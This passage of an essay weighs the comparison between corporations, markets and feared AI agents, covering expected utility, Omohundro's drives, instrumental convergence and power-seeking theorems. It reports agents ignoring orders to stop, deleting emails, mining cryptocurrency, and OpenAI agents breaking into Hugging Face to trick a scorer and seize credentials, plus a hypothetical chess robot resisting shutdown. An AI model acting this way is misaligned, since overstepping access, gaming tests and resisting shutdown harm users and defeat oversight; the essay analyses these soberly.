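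Chiang did not think the fear of AI was a deliberate distraction. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would have gained most from one, yet was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang wanted companies to behave better but did not want to abolish capitalism, and he worried most about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

### Corporations as slow AI

That same month the novelist Charles Stross gave a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018) describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and tries to explain why they act alike. Companies have different aims, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling insurance, but all of them need revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bankrupt or a larger one takes it over. Stross calls this instrumental convergence. His main example is the car industry and the oil, road-building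 and insurance businesses around it. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year, as a side effect of the effort to sell cars.

The convergence he describes has a different cause from the convergence in the theory of AI risk. Competition drives breweries that neglect revenue out of business, so the survivors are those that pursue it. The strawberry-picking AI has no competitors. It seeks land and energy because it has calculated that they will help it pick strawberries, and it would do so even without markets.

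Boing Boing (2017) reported Stross's talk as a claim that business leaders project fears about their own companies onto computers. The published text makes a weaker claim. Stross calls Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind", but his reason for rejecting the prophecy of superintelligent AI is that it is Christianity in disguise.

Some rationalists had already made the comparison before 2017. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post, tells its readers that they probably already belong to an unfriendly AI (UFAI), namely a corporation. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined an economy of automated corporations that runs by itself, like a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer more land to mine. These examples count against Chiang's claim that Silicon Valley created its devil unconsciously, since at least some of the people who feared the machine had noticed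 its resemblance to a corporation.

People have drawn different conclusions from the likeness between corporations and the feared machine. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thinks that the risk of a robot takeover is very small and that society should worry about making corporations behave responsibly. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* welcomes future machines because it likens them to corporations, which it describes as sociopaths that have also done the world a great deal of good.

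### Markets and bureaucracies as shoggoths

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also compare AI with older institutions, but deny that either is an agent. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi 2023) takes its image from an internet joke about language models, a drawing of a shoggoth behind a human mask and a smiley face. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft, artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. The mask and smiley face stand for the training that makes a chatbot sound friendly.

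In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) extends Hayek's account of prices as summaries of scattered knowledge to other institutions. Officials reduce millions of lives to a few categories, opinion polls do the same for what the public wants, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. Such summaries make large societies possible, but they leave a great deal out, and the systems that produce them can ruin people without anyone intending it. In *On Shoggothim*, Shalizi (2023) adds the corporation and the state to the list and observes that these older systems run on human beings.

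If they are right, Chiang has misdescribed both things he compares. His comparison depends on the firm pursuing a goal as single-mindedly as the strawberry-picker, but they think a firm has no mind. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi chose the word "drive" for the way markets and bureaucracies expand, because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. Their list also includes democracy, so the alien quality that people sense in a language model would belong to modern society in general, whether or not it is capitalist.

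This theory is about present language models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) grant that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world and set its own goals as people do. But they argue that large models are no more such systems than library catalogues are, and that making them larger will not change this.

By 2026 the comparison between language models and library catalogues was harder to maintain without qualification. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, lists three incidents from three weeks in March. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger writes as an advocate, and three anecdotes don't show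 how common such incidents are. A language model may well be a summary of human writing, but people can use it to build agents that, unlike a library catalogue, take actions and can ignore an order to stop.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the resemblance. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for winning elections, and a superintelligent machine would optimise for whatever goal it had. Such processes can disregard human values even when information about those values is available. He observed that the people at Facebook know its users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

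He objected to treating the resemblance as evidence that the machine is unreal. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that is no reason to doubt that black holes exist. He thought Chiang's reasoning was even worse, because companies and the feared machine do work in similar ways. He compared this to noticing that a fusion power plant would resemble a star and concluding that nobody will ever build one.

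His example can be taken further. Stars show that fusion is possible. In the same way, if companies already pursue profit against the wishes of many of the people who work in them, they show that people can create a system whose goals its members do not share, and then fail to correct it. Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to give AI good goals when they have failed to teach corporations ethics, but that failure is a reason to be pessimistic about AI.

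Alexander, a psychiatrist, distrusted the diagnosis of projection. He complained that amateur therapists will hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then be astonished to learn that he is abusing them. To show that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, he made up several. In one, James Watson and Francis Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. In another, superstar physicists such as Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything nearby because they themselves drew resources away from the humanities.

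His last objection was that the idea did not begin in Silicon Valley. He credited Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and noted that the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before the tycoons did. If the argument relies only on many people in Silicon Valley now agreeing with the idea, one could equally dismiss global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment. He is right about the dates, since Turing and Wiener were earlier still. But he slightly overstates the idea's distance from California, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both been on the mailing list of the Extropians, who started there.

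Alexander barely addressed the claim that superintelligence could take any form with equal justification, although Chiang's argument depends on it. If there is a good reason to expect a ruthless maximiser, technologists may expect one for that reason, and their expectation needs no psychological explanation. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to supply that reason, and Alexander's readers applied it to Chiang's harmless mathematician. One wrote that a machine that cared only about theorems would, if it could, turn the atoms in your body into part of its brain to prove better theorems. Another pointed out that a mathematician content to sit in a laboratory would not stop somebody else's machine from taking over the world. On insight, a reader replied that the machine would know its makers had wanted something else but would not care, just as people who know that evolution shaped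 them to have as many descendants as possible do not feel obliged to try.

### What Chiang was arguing

Other readers thought that Alexander had missed the point. One, komponisto, took Chiang to mean that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. Unless capitalism were safe, komponisto added, the comparison could not be an argument that AI is safe, and Chiang believes capitalism is dangerous. Another, yodelyak, argued that the organisations most likely to build a runaway machine are companies that care mainly about money, so a less ruthless capitalism would also make AI less risky.

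The readers describe the essay's best argument correctly, but Chiang did not leave the risk from AI entirely open. He writes that the doomsayers are probably sincere but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He is also unworried because the best systems of the day could play Go but were no use for physical tasks, and a robot that could walk into someone's kitchen and scramble eggs was a long way off. This judgement about the technology of 2017 does not depend on his comparison with companies, so someone who thinks it outdated can still accept what he says about Uber and Facebook.

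### How far a firm resembles an AI agent

A company can move no faster than the people in it. Stross concedes that corporations are slow, but the law still lags behind them. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expects regulators to do even worse against true AIs, which could change too fast for any legal process. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, uses Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence: minds that are faster, minds that combine many lesser minds, and minds that think better. Corporations come closest to the second kind. Ten thousand engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone, but they can't do a year's thinking in an afternoon. *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* rightly objects that the gap is closing, since a trading algorithm is already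 "a corporation in a box" that acts at machine speed, but that speed comes from the software.

Firms are also less unified in purpose than the strawberry-picker. Stross lists a firm's aims as its stated goal, profit, expansion into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge, and these often conflict. A sales director may want to launch a product while the lawyers want to wait. The strawberry-picker therefore looks less like Uber than like the firm in a simple economics textbook, which only maximises profit. Nobody knows whether real AI agents would be any more unified than firms, because the thought experiment simply assumes a single goal.

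The greatest difference is that a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, as Coxon did. A company also could not profit from human extinction, since it would have no staff, customers or shareholders left. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio attributes the danger to systems that act in the world without people checking whether their actions are acceptable, whereas a corporation always has somebody who could check.

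How much these people can do is less certain. Stross compares employees to cells, which the body replaces when they stop working, and notes that a company can get rid of even its chief executive. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, Brette adds that most shares in large corporations belong to other organisations with the same goal, such as mutual funds. So people's ability to restrain companies is weak in places, and it will get weaker as companies automate.

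Finally, a company exists only because the law says it does. Britain created a public register of companies in 1844, and a court can fine a registered company, break it up or dissolve it. Regulation has worked well in some industries. Cars in the 1950s did not come with seat belts as standard, and today's cars are far safer because governments required them to be. Regulation can also fail, as Stross argues from the case of Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who later headed the agency that regulates it. But even a company that shapes the law to suit itself needs courts to enforce its contracts and protect its property. An AI agent has no charter for a judge to revoke, so the law is applied to it through its owner, which works as long as the owner controls it.

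The hypothetical machine is free of the slowness, the human members and the legal constraints that hold companies back. Anyone who thinks companies are dangerous therefore has some reason to think such a machine would be more dangerous, provided that someone can build it. The likeness isn't peculiar to capitalism, since a planning ministry that pursues only its targets is as good a model for the strawberry-picker as a company that pursues only its share price. Farrell cites the work of James Scott, an anarchist social scientist, on state planners who forced simplified schemes onto societies that did not fit them, sometimes with horrific human consequences.

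### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if Chiang is right that Musk fears ruthless machines because he has run ruthless companies, concluding from this alone that the machines are harmless would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and benzene does have that structure, even though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

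The origin of a belief matters more when nothing else supports it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that the pill gave them this belief should stop relying on the belief until they have checked a history book, even though Napoleon did lose. A debunking argument is meant to work the same way, by showing people where their belief came from.

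Most social causes of belief differ from the pill, which would have had the same effect whoever had won the battle. Navies paid for astronomy because captains needed to know their position at sea. This interest helps to explain what astronomers came to believe, but it also pushed them towards the truth, since bad tables wrecked ships. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor proposed that people who study science should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. His rule applies to sceptics of AI risk as well. Jensen Huang, for example, dismisses the warnings and sells the chips that AI runs on.

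This suggests two questions to ask about any belief with a suspicious origin:

- Would people in that setting hold the belief whether or not it were true?
- Does the argument for the belief still stand without the premise that the setting supplied?

If people would be just as likely to hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence that it is true. Suppose someone puts the chance of a ruthless superintelligence at 10 per cent before hearing what technologists think. If technologists had an 80 per cent chance of being afraid when the danger was real and a 40 per cent chance when it was not, learning that they are afraid should raise the estimate to about 18 per cent. If their chance of being afraid were 80 per cent in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should not fall, because debunking a belief in this way gives no reason to think it false.

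Chiang's account implies that technologists would fear the machine whether or not it was dangerous. That may be true of some founders, but his own essay contains evidence against it. If ruthless habits produced the fear, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company's motto was "Move fast and break things", should have been among the most frightened, and he was not. People far from Silicon Valley have had the fear too, including Wiener, who distrusted markets. A fair test would check whether founders of ruthless companies are more afraid than founders of gentler ones, which Chiang does not do.

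Several rival accounts of the same fear also rely on resemblance. Stross sees Christianity in it, and Gebru and Torres see eugenics. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, two of which involved enhancing human beings. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* gives a Marxist explanation of why the route through autonomous machines became the famous one: capitalism accustoms people to seeing their own labour as an alien thing that controls them. A simpler explanation is that enhanced people are less frightening because they would still want roughly what people want. These causes could all have contributed, but the ease with which critics find new ones supports Alexander's complaint about resemblances.

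Most of the argument survives without the picture of the firm. The steps that lead from training to misalignment and loss of control can be described without mentioning a company, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were real.

But for strawberry fields to drive humanity extinct, the machine must also never have enough strawberries, and here Chiang's remark that technologists cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue has some force. A person told to pick strawberries stops when the baskets are full. If admiration for founders who never stopped led theorists to assume that the machine wouldn't either, they got the premise from their surroundings, and the argument is weaker without it. If they have an independent reason to expect a machine without moderation, it doesn't matter whom they admired. They usually give a formal reason, from the mathematics of rational choice, which economists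 also use.

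## Whether the theory of dangerous AI agents is borrowed from market economics

In September 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in San Francisco that economists had already described how advanced AI would behave. His company was trying to build a program that could improve itself, and he sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which held the conference. Economics textbooks describe a perfectly rational agent, Homo economicus. Real people differ from it so much that a field, behavioural economics, studies the differences. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, called the textbook theory "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

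There is therefore no need to infer the borrowing from a resemblance, as Chiang did when he compared the feared machine to a company. It is less clear what Omohundro and his successors took from economics besides the mathematics, and whether that includes the machine's lack of moderation.

### Expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory in the 1940s. They imagined an agent that chooses between gambles, and set four conditions, or axioms, on its preferences:

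- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, in its eyes, as getting B for certain.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

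They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, one can give every outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. An expected-utility maximiser compares actions by this sum, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

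The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose the best thing that could happen to Anna tomorrow is a day at the beach, with a utility of 1, and the worst is a day at the dentist, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a day in the library and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the beach and a 30 per cent chance of the dentist, the library has a utility of 0.7. The method works just as well if her best outcome is that a stranger recovers from an illness.

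### Omohundro's chess robot

A machine need not satisfy these axioms, and Omohundro admitted it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history did. He argued instead that violating them wastes resources. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by their own standards. Similarly, a clever bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent beliefs about probability by offering a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

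Animals keep many such flaws because evolution removes only those that harm them in the situations they actually meet. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. A machine able to redesign itself could look for its flaws before they caused harm. He therefore expected self-improving machines of every design to become more and more like the rational agent of economics.

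Omohundro drew the alarming conclusions in a 2008 paper and a short talk on it that March. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that an advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in the talk was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it can play no more games, so its utility function gives almost any action that prevents this a higher expected utility than letting it happen. The robot therefore resists, although nobody gave it a fear of death. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play. It has no reason to care whom it hurts, because its utility function contains only chess. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

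### Bostrom and instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012) turned this into a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He then infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means help with a wide range of goals. He calls this instrumental convergence, and his list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

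He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, he observed, but they do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. His thesis also relies on less economics than Omohundro's, because it only requires an agent to be good at choosing means to its ends. The agent may be inconsistent in other ways.

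A small example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that an agent has one of three goals, and that an outside observer does not know which. It could take over some extra computers, which would raise its chance of success as follows:

| Goal | Chance without the computers | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 20% | 35% |
| Win a chess championship | 50% | 70% |
| Make a million paperclips | 55% | 80% |

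If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, these percentages are also the expected utilities. Taking the computers is the better choice in every row, so the observer doesn't need to know what the agent wants them for to predict that it will take them.

If the computers belong to a hospital and each agent counts taking them as a loss of 0.3, the chess player's expected utility from taking them falls from 0.7 to 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 it already has, so it leaves them alone, as do the other two agents. All three still obey the axioms, and the computers would be just as useful to them as before, so the prediction of theft depends on an assumption about what else the agent values.

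### The argument that the feared AI is economic man

Critics can turn the history of this theory into a short argument:

1. Theorists of AI risk took their model of an agent from economics.
2. Economics models people as self-interested traders.
3. So the AI that these theorists fear is economic man with a faster brain.

Omohundro says he took his model of a rational agent from economics, and Bostrom calls his papers on the subject pioneering. But "economic man" can mean someone selfish or just someone with consistent preferences. In many simple models of markets, economists assume that buyers and sellers care only about what they themselves get, while the axioms require only consistency. Omohundro said that a rational agent might seek wealth or might be an altruist who devotes everything to world peace. Both would have the same reasons to stay in existence and acquire resources, so deriving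 these drives doesn't require assuming that the agent is selfish.

The feared AI also behaves unlike a trader in a market. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected a system to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Markets work only where rules of property and contract make theft and murder unattractive, and in the frightening scenarios the AI is strong enough to ignore them.

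Bostrom also thinks people often accumulate wealth to gain status, friends or mates, and he warns that a machine without these social motives might accumulate far more. His argument for unlimited acquisition concerns a singleton, which by definition has no serious competitors. He adds that competition among several equally powerful agents might limit expansion, because expanding may not be worthwhile or the others may already have taken everything.

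Thompson (2026), an economist who does treat the machine as economic man, reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Bostrom. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc for paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. If people can punish theft harshly enough, buying the zinc is better for the machine than stealing it. If the machine is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move away from it when it takes too much. If it has no rivals but values the future, it still does best to leave people enough to keep producing, just as a dictator who expects a long reign prefers taxing to plundering. Even a machine with no long-term interest in humanity cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance. Thompson finds that the worst outcome requires a machine that people can neither punish nor escape and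 that also disregards the future.

Except in the case of punishment, his results hold only if people produce something that the machine could not make more efficiently with the same land and energy. A superintelligence might soon be able to make everything itself, so this is a weak guarantee. But his paper does show that thinking of AI as economic man need not lead to the doctrine, because an agent that calculates the gains from trade has at least one reason to keep its trading partners alive.

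Omniorthogonal's blog post *AI and capitalism* (2017) makes the looser claim that AI and capitalism descend from a common ancestor, "systematized instrumental rationality", and so have similar dangers. The post concedes that earlier AI researchers were also inspired by Freud and Piaget, and that the narrower idea of rationality belongs mainly to the debate about AI risk. This history is plausible, but the same kind of rationality also served planned economies. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how a plywood trust could get the greatest output from its machines, and he later recommended his methods for planning the whole economy.

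### Whether the machine can have enough

The mathematics also allows an agent to be moderate. A strawberry-picking agent could have a utility of 1 if it has filled ten baskets and 0 if it has not. It would satisfy all four axioms and gain nothing from filling an eleventh basket.

Bostrom saw a difficulty with such limited goals. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips can never be certain that it has made 32 good ones. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and one more round of inspection and repair would make it 99.9 per cent sure. That round adds 0.009 to its expected utility, and the next perhaps 0.0009. As long as checking has no downside for the machine, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire more equipment for it. But if it counts taking other people's property as a loss of just 0.01, it will not take any even for the first round.

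Bostrom himself says the argument applies if the agent gives up nothing relevant by acquiring resources. He had reasons to expect that it would give up little in the case that worried him most. An agent with mature technology could launch a single self-copying probe to collect resources across much of the universe, so even a small benefit would justify the launch. This argument comes from engineering and physics rather than from the axioms. The axioms also don't imply the further assumption that the machine gives no weight to the people already using the resources.

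That assumption had a practical basis. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human values, and a simple goal leaves out nearly everything that could weigh against pursuing it. Omohundro agreed about the danger but thought designers could reduce it by writing limits on resources, or concern for others, into a machine's goals. Neither man needed to admire ruthless founders to think this way, so Chiang's explanation is unnecessary here. But both were thinking of goals that a programmer specifies, and whether today's trained systems will lack moderation depends on what training produces.

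### Whether real systems will be maximisers

Markets enter the theory in one place, Omohundro's explanation of why agents become consistent. He observed that competitors have an incentive to find an agent's irrational habits and use them to take its money, so an economy pushes agents towards rationality. He also listed natural selection and self-improvement as pressures, so the argument doesn't depend on a market. But the argument is most convincing for an agent surrounded by clever bookmakers. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that expects to meet none, or refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and avoids the effort of correcting them.

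Even some people who accept the other axioms doubt the axiom of completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music without being indifferent between them, because a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice. The mathematician Robert Aumann, whom Omohundro credits with extending the theory, published a version without this axiom in 1962. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent with such gaps in its preferences can still avoid exploitation simply by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

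Another objection is that the theorem's axioms are too easy to satisfy. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that a robot that does nothing but twitch also maximises expected utility, if its utility function gives the highest value to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does. The chess robot is dangerous because it pursues a goal in the world beyond its own movements and will look for new ways to reach it when someone blocks the old ones, but the axioms do not require an agent to do either.

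People may build such agents anyway because they are useful. Thompson compares them to a mechanic. A customer just asks the mechanic to stop a car from making an odd noise, because explaining every step of the repair would take longer than it is worth. This usefulness is a better reason than the theorem to expect AI systems to pursue goals, and it applies to armies and public hospitals as well as businesses.

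### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals would lead an agent to seek power, which they defined roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and later choose one of three rooms. This gives four possible outcomes, each with a different reward, and the four rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways. An agent that always obtains the highest reward will shut down in the 6 cases where shutting down has that reward, and stay on in the other 18. With more rooms, it will stay on in a larger share of cases. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to agents that do not choose perfectly.

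The proof has no premise about money, property or rivals. Its weakness is its claim about "most" goals, which treats goals as if they were chosen at random, when developers do not choose them that way. It also uses "power" in a very mild sense, to mean keeping options open. An agent that stays switched on so that it can visit a room has power in this sense, even though it takes nothing from anyone.

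J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent with random desires, but is more sceptical. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer choices that leave it more options later. He does not find a general tendency to acquire resources or to improve itself. This is not very surprising, because random desires might include a dislike of owning things, whereas the agents in the table above had no feelings about computers as such. Gallow and Turner agree that a goal-seeking agent tends to keep its options open. They disagree mainly about how far this supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe, and Gallow thinks the support is weak at best.

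In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that AI threatens human extinction needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad concludes that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish this.

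He is right that usefulness alone does not establish it. But a single agent without scruples could cause a catastrophe if it were powerful enough, so a worried reader does not need a claim about a wide range of agents. This reply shows only that catastrophe might happen, not that it is the default result of building superintelligence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom and the sceptics. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a machine that wants to cure a disease would have more use for a laboratory than an army, while one that wants territory would have more use for the army. The idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance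 of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, the theory is a poor guide to how ordinary AI systems will behave, but a better guide to the extremely capable systems Bostrom had in mind.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce the necessary disregard for people, though he accepts that training often goes wrong on a small scale. One agent, rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. But language models understand instructions far better than that agent did. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker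 evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task.

### What OpenAI's agents did

A month after Thorstad's paper appeared, the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. They had been working on a set of cybersecurity tests, some of which contained mistakes that made them impossible. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

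The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused, and the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes its reasoning, which called the activity malicious. Moral understanding restrained only some of the agents, which makes GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad less reassuring.

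The attack also provides evidence for instrumental convergence that does not depend on premises from economics, such as that the agents had consistent preferences or a utility function. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, lists shared infrastructure and login credentials among the things that agents hoped to gain by joining. These are resources in Omohundro's sense, and the agents sought them as a means to a passing score. This supports the modest claim that agents with a narrow goal will sometimes seize access that nobody gave them. It does not come close to showing that they would seek power over humanity, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

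The agents did not behave much like the selfish individual of economic theory. Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, was struck by how they put collective efforts above individual goals, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some risked failing their own tests to obtain information for the others. The volunteers often gave up little, though. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and in one case argued that the volunteer's score was already lost. Bostrom had also suggested that software able to copy itself may care more about the survival of its goals than about any particular copy. The behaviour is therefore evidence against selfishness, but an expected-utility maximiser with an unselfish goal could have done the same.

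All this comes from a restricted investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of the agents' activity. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Also, what an agent writes while it works may not fully explain why it acts.

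The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so nobody can say how much of it was due to commerce. The main model was unreleased, and OpenAI describes it as highly persistent. Customers want agents that keep going when a task is difficult, so a company has a commercial reason to reward persistence, perhaps until its agents cheat instead of giving up. But the agents were trying to get a test score, and a university or government laboratory could train a system on the same tests and get the same result.

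METR has called for studies that would trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These studies could identify which rewards were responsible. Finding out whether competition led OpenAI to choose those rewards would also require comparing OpenAI with a developer that uses similar methods but has no rivals. Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents with rogue agents, but they sell AI in the same market as OpenAI, so neither can serve as that comparison.

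## Whether market competition is what makes AI development dangerous

Every leading AI developer has rivals, so nobody can compare a company that races with one that doesn't. People who blame markets for the danger therefore argue from incentives and from what companies have done when safety slowed them down. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, makes this argument in a book and in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. In the cover story, he took the warnings of extinction seriously and complained that socialists had left the subject to the technology industry.

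### Lovely's argument

The people who build advanced AI collect the profits if it works but share the losses with everyone else if it goes wrong. A company that stops to test its system gives a rival time to win its customers and has more trouble raising money for its next model. Good intentions don't protect it for long, because investors can move their money to a less scrupulous company. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's AI company, as doubting that intentions matter much under such pressure.

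Google's reaction to ChatGPT is Lovely's best example. The company declared a "code red", revised how much risk it would accept and rushed out Bard, a chatbot its own employees had called "cringe-worthy" and "a pathological liar". A Google researcher wrote to Lovely that big companies hurrying to gain market share saw safety as "a kind of silly distraction". Investors were also rewarding speed. Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI, gained nearly $1 trillion in value in the year after ChatGPT came out.

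Lovely also describes how investors gained influence over organisations that had tried to keep them out. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent laboratories with a mission. By 2024 DeepMind belonged to Google, and the other two had taken billions from large technology companies. A developer at one leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly to raise funds, but that the investors then pressed for more profit.

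In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, most of whom threatened to accept, and Altman returned within a week. Lovely notes that later reporting attributed the dismissal to distrust of Altman rather than to an immediate worry about safety, so the episode is poor evidence of how OpenAI weighs safety against profit. It is better evidence of how little the board could do against a major investor and employees who were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

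Much of this evidence comes from 2023, and some of it from anonymous insiders. Bard's fabrications were embarrassing, but it takes a further inference to get from them to a machine that kills people. Lovely is also a campaigner. *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, a post on his website, says he sits on the board of Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that called a national walkout against AI for October 20, 2026. Still, Google did lower its standards when a rival moved first, as we would expect if his argument were right.

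Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) describes general AI as a machine that produces labour itself, which would explain why investors expect such enormous returns. *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, his summary of the book, divides the problem of controlling AI into four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what people want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. In the economic layer, unregulated companies do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best", and in the geopolitical layer, fear of foreign enemies drives a race between countries.

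The economic claim is that competition rewards the kinds of safety that buyers can see. A bank, for example, will not buy an AI agent that empties customers' accounts. But competition offers little reward for making an unprecedented catastrophe slightly less likely, especially when most of the victims would not be customers.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, explains that he calls himself an AI "reformer" because he thinks present harms, such as chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, have the same causes as the possible catastrophes: "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". The reviewer finds that Lovely successfully rebuts most of the arguments he takes on, and contrasts his bird's-eye view with books that look at AI from workers' point of view.

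Two of the causes on Lovely's list, rivalry and concentrated power, seem to have opposite effects. If rivalry makes companies careless, concentrating power in one company should make it more careful.

### A race between two developers

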